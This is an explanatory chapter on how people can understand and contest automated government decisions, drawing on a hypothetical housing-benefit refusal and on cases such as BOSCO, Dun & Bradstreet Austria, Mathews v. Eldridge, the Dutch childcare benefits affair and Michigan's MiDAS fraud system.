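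French law also requires an administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm, even partly, to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the administration must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and from what sources, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this statement has been void. Because the administration has to give the details only on request, they mostly reach people who already suspect a mistake.

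Anna Novak's refusal might read like this:

> Your application for housing benefit has been processed. Assessed income: €2,500. The requirements of section 12 of the Housing Benefit Act are not met. This letter was generated automatically and is valid without a signature. The usual legal remedies are available.

The office has cited a rule and given a figure, but Novak cannot tell what section 12 requires, where the €2,500 came from or how to object. She may assume that the office counts something she does not understand, such as her rent deposit. A better letter is longer, though not by much:

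> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. A computer program made this decision, and no official has looked at your claim yet. You can get housing benefit if your income is no more than €1,800 a month (section 12, Housing Benefit Act). The program calculated your income as €2,500 a month. It found two jobs in the national income register under your name and date of birth, one paying €1,100 a month and the other €1,400. If you do not have two jobs, please tell us, as we may have mixed up your record with someone else's. You can object free of charge until 14 April, online, by phone, by post or at our office. Please send your latest wage slips if you have them. An official with the power to change the decision will check your claim. You can also ask us for a copy of all the data we used.

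The mention of two jobs will probably help Novak most, because she will know at once that it is wrong. The letter leaves out the second employer's name and address because the job may be a stranger's. The same layout would also expose the program's other fault, since a parent whose letter listed the same €200 of child maintenance twice would have a good chance of noticing.

An office that can print this letter knows that its program found two records, so it would do even better to have someone compare the two before sending anything.

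### Keeping a record of each step

The office can write the better letter only if its program stores the two incomes as well as their sum. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made this point in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Claimants and their lawyers could hardly challenge a rule if nobody could tell them the system had applied it.

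Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems, recording the facts and rules behind every small step towards a decision. In Novak's case, the trail would show the search by name and date of birth, the two incomes and the limit then in force. The agency could generate the notice from this record. Citron also wanted officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's output, so that they would be less inclined to trust it blindly.

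When American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, they weigh the likely benefit of a safeguard against its cost. Citron argued that when the safeguard is an expert examination of a program, courts should count the benefit to everyone whose case the program will decide, since a correction helps them all. The examination looks too expensive if courts consider only a dispute over one person's rent.

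An audit trail has to be designed into the program, because an office cannot reconstruct steps that the program never stored. The trail records only what the program did. In Novak's case, it would show that the program joined two records, but someone would still have to find out that they belong to two women. For a learned model, the trail can preserve the data, the model version and the score, but it will contain no rule linking the data to the score.

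### Legal reasons and causal accounts

A legal reason connects a decision to the law. The office refuses Novak because it believes she earns €2,500 and section 12 sets a limit of €1,800. A causal account describes how the system arrived at its output. In Novak's case, it would include the search by name and date of birth. For a learned model, it might show which data raised a score and by how much.

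Courts ask a caseworker which facts she relied on and which rule she applied, not how her brain reached the decision. Some administrative lawyers think the same standard is enough for software, and they have a point. A claimant gains little from a list of 40,000 numerical weights, and an accurate account of those weights would not show that refusing the claim was lawful.

The legal reason given for a decision can be well worded and still have little to do with how the decision was made. An office could refuse everyone whose secret score is above 0.8, then have an official or a language model write a plausible justification. A court can question a caseworker about her reasons, but to find out why a program produced a result, someone has to examine the program or test it.

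| Who is asking | What they want to know | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Is there something to object to? | The rule, the facts about her and their sources |
| The official who reviews the case | Are the facts and the result right? | The audit trail and evidence from outside the system |
| A court or supervisor | Does the program follow the law in every case? | The rules as programmed, test results and sometimes the code |
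| Someone with a high risk score | Did wrong or forbidden data raise it? | A causal account of the score, and the data used |

When a decision applies a fixed income limit, the claimant rarely needs more than the legal reason and the data used. She also needs to know what caused the system's output if that output is itself the ground for the decision, or if the law forbids certain factors. For example, a statute might let the housing office suspend payments if it has reasonable grounds to suspect undeclared income. A risk score of 0.81 does not provide such grounds, so the office has to name facts that justify the suspicion. The claimant must also be able to find out whether her nationality contributed to the score.

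### What courts have required

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities receive individual annual budgets for care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the case-summary site Midpage, the state changed the weights, the variables and a constant in the formula that sets these budgets in July 2011. Many budgets fell, and the notices sent to recipients gave the new amount without explaining the reduction.

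The participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the state drafted a longer notice. The new notice, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2012), cited several regulations and named the inventory of needs the department used to calculate the budget. The judge rejected it because participants still could not tell why they were getting less. In June 2015 the federal appeals court agreed that the original notices were inadequate. According to Courthouse News, it held that an agency must give its reason in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports that in 2016 the trial judge also found that the state was arbitrarily depriving participants of their property rights, and ordered substantial further safeguards.

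When a benefit falls, people need to know what has changed since the last decision. A participant whose needs were the same as the year before would look for a mistake in her assessment, even though the state had changed the formula.

The Houston school district gave its teachers some explanation, but they could not check it. A private company, which kept its software secret, calculated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and the district used these scores in deciding whom to dismiss. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. Each teacher's score also depended on the others', so correcting one mistake could have meant recalculating every score. The two sides settled that autumn, before any final judgment, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores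 they could not verify.

In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, ruled on permits for farms near protected nature areas. Authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit there. Environmental groups opposed the permits but could not see how the program produced its figures. The court held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions used in the program in full and in good time, without waiting for a request, and in a form people can assess. Otherwise the program would be a black box to opponents, putting them at a disadvantage in court.

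Italy's Council of State applied similar principles to an algorithm that assigned schoolteachers to posts across the country. Teachers complained that it had ignored their stated preferences and sent them far from home. In April 2019 the court ruled that people must be able to know who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it uses. The administration must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule it expresses, so that citizens can understand it and judges can review it. In December 2019 the court added that an algorithm must not discriminate or be the only basis for a decision.

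In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what information the individual should receive. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should also receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

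Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, because people need that explanation to contest the result. It must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Even a complex decision must be explained, and the agency had to explain why its account differed from the result the operator received.

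In Spain, the dispute was over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details and see a green or red flag, which they must follow. Suppliers and applicants learn the reason only when the check cannot be completed. Civio (2025), a foundation that monitors public institutions, first asked for the code in 2018, after finding errors that affected widows and large families. The program demanded consent from large families that the rules did not require.

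The ministry had offered a functional description of BOSCO. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because nobody could compare the program with the law in detail without seeing its instructions. The court also noted that errors multiply in an automated system and that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

The EU court found that a formula was too complex to give the person affected as an explanation, and the Spanish court found that a watchdog needed more than a description of the program. These rulings are compatible because the two readers need different information. A pensioner wants to know why the program gave her a red flag, whereas Civio wants to know whether it wrongly gives red flags to widows. A public body should expect to provide both kinds of information.

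### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation to some people who have none under the GDPR because an official took a meaningful part in the decision. It applies when a deployer, such as a benefit office, bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an official makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

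The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because lawmakers did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems for benefits and visas as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027. Anyone who relied on Article 86 sooner would have to persuade a court that the Act's list of high-risk uses is enough to make a system high-risk. It seems safer to assume that the right will have little practical effect before December 2027.

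EU or national law can make exceptions to the article, which applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. It also does not mention the source code or a copy of the data. Novak probably could not use it, because the Act is unlikely to cover the housing office's fixed-rule program. She would have to rely on the GDPR and on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

### Why an explanation may not be enough

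From a counterfactual explanation, a person learns what would have had to be different for her to get another result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Austrian court could accept this kind of explanation. It takes little work to produce and is easy to understand, and the agency can provide it without disclosing its model.

Telling people what would have changed the decision can also mislead them. Suppose a mother earns €1,600 a month and receives €200 in child maintenance. Her income is €1,800, exactly the limit for housing benefit, so she qualifies. The program counts the maintenance twice, gets €2,000 and refuses her. The office writes that she would have qualified with €200 less income. The program would indeed have approved her then, but she might respond by working fewer hours to get a benefit she is already entitled to.

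In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, from contestability, which is information someone can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. Recourse assumes the decision was right. They argue that for contesting a decision, counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data, and that it is simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

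The wording of an explanation can affect whether someone notices a mistake. Novak would see the mistake if she were told that she would have qualified with an income of €1,800 or less, because she earns €1,100. If she were told only that her income needed to be €700 lower, she might conclude that the limit was €400.

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so the office can choose which one to give. A man with a high fraud score might have avoided suspicion if he had reported his rent on time, and also if he had held a different nationality. He needs the second explanation to contest the decision, but the office has a strong incentive to send him the first. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask a model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a caseworker's help. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model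 or infer personal data from its answers.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves mathematically, for counterfactuals and two other common techniques for explaining models, that an explanation can reveal an error without showing that the decision being contested is wrong. If the explanation of a person's result conflicts with a sound intuition, for instance because two nearly identical people get opposite results, the model must be wrong somewhere near that person's data, but it may still be right about that person. The paper argues that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision: wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models.

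Suppose the housing office trains ten equally accurate fraud models on the same data, and six of them flag a particular tenant. If she should be flagged, four models are wrong about her, and if she should not, six are. If the office picks one of the ten at random, it therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking one that is wrong about her. In general, if a share *f* of the models flags someone, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *f* and 1 − *f*.

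The office could reply that it had good grounds for preferring the model it chose. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, since ten models that all draw on the same faulty register would give the same wrong result for Novak. Freiesleben and colleagues assume correct data in this part of their proof and treat wrong data separately. One of their examples of wrong data is a record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

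For Novak and the mother with the maintenance payment, a test with other inputs would be more useful. Novak could enter €1,100 and see the program grant her claim, which would show that the rule works and her data are wrong. The mother could enter her correct wages and maintenance and see the program refuse her again, which would suggest that the calculation is wrong.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a legal right to such tests before anyone goes to court. He examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. In the disputes that had an outcome, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11.

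The striking contrast does not show that evidence changed the outcomes. There are only eleven cases, and people with strong cases are more likely to find lawyers who can obtain evidence. Stewart, who did all the coding himself, acknowledges these selection effects. His definition of partial access adds to the problem because it includes claimants who could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants already have a better case than most.

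Even so, the 2026 papers make a good argument that a counterfactual is not enough. The Court of Justice did not rule out requiring more, and it pointed out that the GDPR separately entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them, so that they can check whether the data are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably also supports tests with other inputs and information about disagreement between models, but no ruling described here has held this. A housing office can sensibly start by printing the data in the letter, as in Novak's better notice, and add a counterfactual for people who want to plan ahead.

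### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Companies that sell software to governments often argue that disclosure would reveal their work to competitors. The judge in Houston accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but did not accept that the district could therefore use a secret method to dismiss people. If secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the judge's remedy was to drop the policy. Italy's Council of State reasoned that firms that supply tools for the exercise of public authority accept the transparency this requires.

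The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that an organisation relying on a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because the provision denied access, as a rule, whenever access would reveal a trade secret, instead of having the interests weighed case by case. Under this approach, however, a claimant has to start proceedings to get an answer. A public body can spare claimants this step by writing disclosure terms into the contract before it buys the software.

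In the BOSCO case, the state owned the copyright. The Tribunal Supremo gave this little weight because the ministry had not written the program to compete in a market. It suggested confidentiality undertakings and limits on use to prevent abuse. The state's stronger argument was security. A ministry official had reported that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach connected databases, including tax records and information about victims of domestic violence. The court accepted that publication increases this risk, but reasoned that the risk exists for any program, so if it were decisive, nobody could ever obtain public source code. The judges added that outside scrutiny also reveals weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

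Another objection is that people who know how a system works will game it. Huang and Grote take this seriously, partly because privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn. But this is a weak argument against disclosing eligibility rules. Parliament publishes the €1,800 limit, and a tenant who turns down overtime to stay below it is obeying the law.

The objection is stronger for systems that select people for fraud checks, because fraudsters who knew the indicators could avoid them. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, a system that linked data from many agencies to find likely benefit fraud. But in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life, partly because neither citizens nor judges could check how the system worked. An agency can reasonably keep some indicators from the general public, but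 it goes too far if it also keeps them from the court or cites a score against someone without disclosing the facts behind it.

### What public registers add

A public register lists the systems that a government uses, usually with their purpose, their data and the office in charge. People can consult it without having received a decision, so it is useful to journalists, advice centres and researchers. If the housing office's entry showed that its program matches people by name and date of birth, a tenants' association might see the risk of mistaken matches before anyone lost money. French law requires most larger public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

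But Novak cannot learn from a general register entry that the program decided her claim or that it found two jobs. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing any such instrument with four questions: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the result. Registers tend to cover the first two at most. The paper cites a study that found Canada's federal AI register made systems visible without giving people a way to contest them.

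Requirements to keep inventories of AI uses also seem more likely to survive policy changes than duties to individuals. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out. Its replacement, M-25-21, kept the inventories but dropped both duties. Gaikwad and colleagues found that a North Carolina framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but makes this requirement unenforceable.

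Registers limited to AI may omit simple programs like the housing office's, and the EU's database of high-risk systems will keep entries on policing, migration and asylum in a section closed to the public. A register's description also does not prove that a program works as described, which is why Civio wanted the code. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is now preparing further requests based on the BOSCO judgment, and that its priorities include algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

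## Handling a challenge and correcting everyone hit by the same error

The fuller refusal letter shows Anna Novak that the program has credited her with a job she doesn't have, so she objects. Rules set long before she applied determine the deadline, who must prove what, whether she gets any money while she waits, and what the official who handles her case may question. If she wins, the housing office must also decide what to do for the other people whose records the program joined.

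### From objection to court

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out the stages of a challenge in Australian law, which resemble those in many countries. A person affected by a decision can ask for a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons behind it. She usually starts with internal review by the agency, and may then be able to go to an independent tribunal. Both the agency and the tribunal can decide the case afresh on its merits. On judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, and if it did not, the court normally orders the agency to decide again. Even if a court agrees with Novak, she may therefore have to wait for a new decision.

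Some disputes need only a way to correct a form. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how different legal systems would treat an invented case based on real events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus, and the platform displays a page saying that she does not qualify. The page gives no reason, and she cannot correct or resubmit the application. The responsible office later tells her that the page was a formal refusal. Conticelli thinks a refusal without reasons or a hearing would probably be open to review, but the owner would by then need a legal procedure to find out whether she had mistyped a number.

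If a correction does not settle the matter, a different official from the one who confirmed the decision should review it. The reviewer should work out Novak's income from her wage slips before opening the program's calculation, just as a caseworker should when checking a recommendation. If the two figures differ, the reviewer has to find out why before deciding.

The event that starts Novak's deadline for objecting matters more than the deadline's length. An office can count from the day it posts a letter, the day it places a message in an online account, or the day she could reasonably have read it. Counting from the upload is easiest for the office and worst for someone who has stopped using the account. The office also needs a deadline for completing its review, because a tenant who pays rent monthly gains little from a review that takes half a year. It should accept late objections for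 good reason, especially when the person could not have discovered the error from the letter.

**Burden of proof.** Someone who claims a benefit normally has to show that she qualifies, and Novak's wage slips do that. An office that wants money back should have to show that it overpaid, and one that alleges fraud should also have to show intent. Automation can reverse this burden without any change in the law if reviewers treat the program's output as established and expect the claimant to disprove it. It makes sense to require evidence from whichever side can obtain it. Novak cannot get a certificate that she does not work across town, but the tax office can look up the address and employer in the second record within minutes.

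**Payment in the meantime.** In German law an objection normally suspends a decision until the authority has dealt with it, with many exceptions, including for taxes. Suspension helps a person whose benefit the office wants to cut or whose past payments it wants to recover. It doesn't help Novak, because suspending a refusal doesn't give her money for rent. She would need a provisional payment, which the office could grant based on her wage slips and recover if her objection failed.

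Lyons and colleagues ask whether a person can contest only the result in her own case, or also the data, the decision rules and how developers derived the model. The answer determines how many people a successful challenge can help.

| What Novak disputes | Her argument | Who can put it right | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The job paying €1,400 is not mine | Reviewing official | Novak |
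| The application of the rule | Without that job I am under the limit | Reviewing official | Novak |
| The rule | A name and birth date do not identify a person | Whoever controls the program | Everyone with a double match |
| The use of the system | No program should refuse rent support unaided | Head of the office, a court or parliament | Every claimant |

Reviewing officials can seldom rewrite a program, but they can have a duty to report an error to someone who can. They must also be free to consider facts the program has no field for. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit for which the legal test is "medical necessity". A program may check for certain conditions, but an applicant must be able to show necessity in some other way, because the program's criteria do not replace the statute's. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability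 in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who want to dispute the use of the system at all need to know why an organisation developed and deployed it, as well as how it reached their result.

### How much of a hearing comes before the money stops

American courts have developed the most explicit test for whether an agency must hear someone before acting or may do so afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before welfare payments stop, recipients must receive adequate notice of the reasons, a chance to speak in person and question the witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker who relies only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The Court reasoned that a recipient who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she fights the decision.

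Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this to disability insurance. George Eldridge had answered a questionnaire about his health, and the agency, after consulting medical reports, told him that it proposed to end his benefit. He replied in writing and lost the benefit without a hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, and set out three factors for deciding such cases:

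1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge's benefit did not depend on poverty, so the Court thought losing it temporarily would usually do less harm than losing welfare. Doctors' reports can be assessed on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. Eldridge had been able to see his file and respond, and would get back pay if he won. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, offering reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

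Novak's refusal is close to the American case, but she is a new applicant, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same constitutional protection as recipients. Suppose instead that she already receives €300 a month and the program rechecks existing awards once a year. It finds two records, adds the incomes and stops her payments that night.

Her interest is closer to that of a welfare recipient than to Eldridge's, because she needs the money for rent. Courts do not put figures on the other two factors, but an office can. Let *r* be the chance that a cut is wrong under the present procedure, *s* the chance with an added safeguard, *L* the harm a wrongful cut does, and *C* the safeguard's cost per case. The safeguard is worth having if

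(*r* − *s*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose the program would cut 300 awards a year because of double matches, 100 of them wrongly. The office considers writing to each tenant first and having an official compare the two records, which would take a month and prevent 80 of the 100 wrongful cuts. The risk of a wrongful cut would fall from 33 to about 7 per cent. The check would cost €10 per case. The office would also pay another month's benefit to the 200 people who are not entitled to it and recover only half, adding an average of €100 per case. The safeguard is worth its total cost of €110 per case if a wrongful cut does more than about €410 worth of harm, which is less than a tenant loses when two months' benefit is withheld.

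If the program were more accurate and only 1 per cent of the cuts were wrong, the same safeguard would be worthwhile only if each wrongful cut did about €20,000 of harm. The office could then do the check in a week, which would lower that threshold to about €6,000. To choose sensibly, the office needs to know its error rate. It should measure the rate for double matches separately, because an average over all cuts would hide the risk.

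Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's three factors left out the dignity of the person concerned. Someone accused of concealing income may want to be heard even if a hearing is unlikely to change the outcome. This objection is stronger for fraud findings than for arithmetic, and it is one reason to treat the inequality as a minimum.

### Different rights to contest, and what people think of them

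A statute can grant a right to contest without saying much about how it works. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right modelled on due process, in addition to audits and other controls on whole systems. They classify such rights by whether the legislature fixes the content in advance (a rule) or leaves it to later interpretation (a standard), and by whether the law provides only a procedure or also a substantive right that the person can enforce through it. Housing benefit law could take any of the four resulting forms.

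| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Tenants may contest an automated refusal | They may contest it, and the office must correct unfair results |
| Rule | Tenants have 60 days to object, and an official must answer within 30 | The same deadlines apply, and the office must repay any benefit lost through another person's data |

The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR is a procedural standard. It sets no deadline and does not specify what the reviewer must examine or when the reviewer must change the result. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is far more exact. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within 90. The company may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Cardholders therefore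 have more precisely defined rights than people contesting an automated refusal of benefits.

Detailed rules suit large numbers of similar cases and people without lawyers, although an office can meet every deadline and still reject every challenge. Standards adapt better to unfamiliar systems, but the first claimants have to go to court to find out what the right to contest means. Rules seem the better choice for bulk benefit decisions, with an open clause for cases the drafters did not foresee.

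There is also some experimental evidence on whether a right to contest makes a process seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an invented case in which a bank's algorithm refused a loan to someone called Kim. The researchers randomly varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Some participants read that Kim could object and add information, others that a new person would decide afresh, and the rest that there was no way to contest.

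The chance to contest clearly raised participants' ratings of how fair the procedure was. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and a further statistical test gave moderate evidence that it had none. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received. The two ways of contesting did about equally well overall.

Participants still did not think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at an average of −1.84 with no right to contest, −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. In written comments, many also asked for more human involvement, so the result does not mean that they were indifferent to it. They may have wanted someone to talk to rather than someone who checks uncertain cases out of sight. In 21 interviews about public AI, Yurrita and co-authors found that people who had rented out their homes wanted clear responsibility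 and help with understanding and contesting decisions.

The experiment measured the impressions of onlookers who had not lost anything, and a procedure can seem fair while correcting few errors. The findings therefore don't justify a housing office dropping checks before decisions go out. They suggest, however, that an office that spends its whole budget on checks claimants never see will get little credit for them.

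### When the courts share the authority's mistake

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair had a right to object and to appeal, and many used it. The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. The tax authority held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove she paid all but €100 of the cost. Under a proportionate reading, she would keep 99 per cent of the benefit and repay €90, but under the authority's reading she would have to repay the full €9,000.

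The Council of State, which had demanded so much transparency in its judgment on the nitrogen program AERIUS, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years, and lower courts mostly followed. An objection could help a parent who found a missing receipt, but not one who argued that the consequence was disproportionate, because the authority and the highest court agreed that the statute left no choice. In some cases the authority also gave judges incomplete files, so they could not see how it had built up its suspicions.

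The National Ombudsman, who can investigate patterns as well as single complaints, reported in 2017 on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. The Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of the families and recommended compensation. The Council of State did not change its case law until 23 October 2019, when it held that the law allowed a proportionate benefit after all and that the authority had to weigh the effects of recovery on the parent. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administrative courts had for years neglected their task of protecting individuals. In its own review in 2021, the Council of State acknowledged that it should have changed its case law sooner.

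Better data or a more attentive caseworker would have saved some of these families, but not those who really had failed to prove a small payment, because the problem was the rule itself. Appeals can correct a rule for everyone, as the 2019 rulings eventually did, but until then each family's defeat made the next more likely because judges treated the question as settled. An authority that keeps winning may take this as confirmation that its rule is sound. It would do better to record what happens to the people who lose, and to reconsider a rule that regularly turns small shortfalls into large debts.

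### Michigan's fraud program

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the system could take a case from first suspicion to debt collection without staff involvement.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had told the agency in their claims. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of establishing, but the program recorded anyone who did not answer as having deliberately misled the agency. It did the same for people who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant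 to give false information.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But it had also recommended that the form explain the accusation clearly and that an examiner review the program's recommendations. The agency's new form did not give the facts behind the suspicion, and it dropped an earlier warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud.

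Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency put it in an online mailbox that they may have had no reason to check, since many had stopped claiming benefits, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. It mailed other letters to old addresses. After a fraud finding, the program issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither properly explained why it thought the person had acted deliberately. The agency also didn't tell people that they could appeal late for good cause. If a person didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for repayment and then seized their tax refunds, and the agency later took part of people's wages.

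Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. An examiner had opened her case, so the process was not fully automatic, but the agency still found fraud because she had not answered the questionnaire.

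The agency's letters to Kristen Mendyk went to a house she had left. It took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. The system's log showed that her case had passed through several stages within seconds, late in the evening, with entries marked "batch", the label for automatic steps. A witness for the agency still said an examiner had made the decisions. Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but denied doing so intentionally. She later signed a settlement in her bankruptcy case that admitted fraud.

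Grant Bauserman did see his notice, which demanded $19,910, and protested in time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund before dealing with the protest. Three months later, the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, cancelled the findings and returned the money. His case shows why a right to challenge needs a rule that stops collection until the challenge is decided.

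### What the re-examination found

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to recheck old ones. The first results covered 22,427 findings that the program had made on its own, and reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017).

That famous figure is not the final one. In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing every unappealed fraud case from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017).

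| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these make about 44,000 reversals. The agency had wrongly found fraud in these cases, but in most of them people had still received benefits they were not entitled to, without meaning to deceive anyone. In others, the agency had matched an employer's quarterly wages to weeks in which the person had not earned them, a mistake similar to the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), midway through the review the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversed cases, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. Refunds eventually totalled more than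 $20.8 million.

Investigators did better than the program alone, but reviewers still reversed almost half of the findings investigators had handled. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the investigators contributed. The investigators used the same decision rules as the program, which probably limited how much they could add.

Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from those two years. The review covered another 62,784, nearly thirteen times as many. It reached people who had missed the deadline or never read the letter, whom better appeal hearings could not have reached.

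### The lawsuits over MiDAS

The federal case that helped the most people was *Zynda v. Arwood*, against agency officials. In the settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings it had made while it was using automatic decisions. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

Bauserman and others sued the agency for damages in the state courts. The agency argued that people could already use the ordinary appeals in unemployment law. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of Michigan's constitution unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. The court found that an appeal over one person's benefits was not an adequate remedy for the way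 the agency had used MiDAS. Two dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors and refused damages under it.

The State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records that a judge gave final approval to the state's $20 million settlement in January 2024. This was more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings. The money was for people who had paid, or whose tax refunds the agency had seized, without a chance to be heard. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) contrasts this group with the roughly 40,000 people the agency said it had wrongly accused. The lawyers received 9,989 submissions, and just over 3,000 people qualified, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders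 will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

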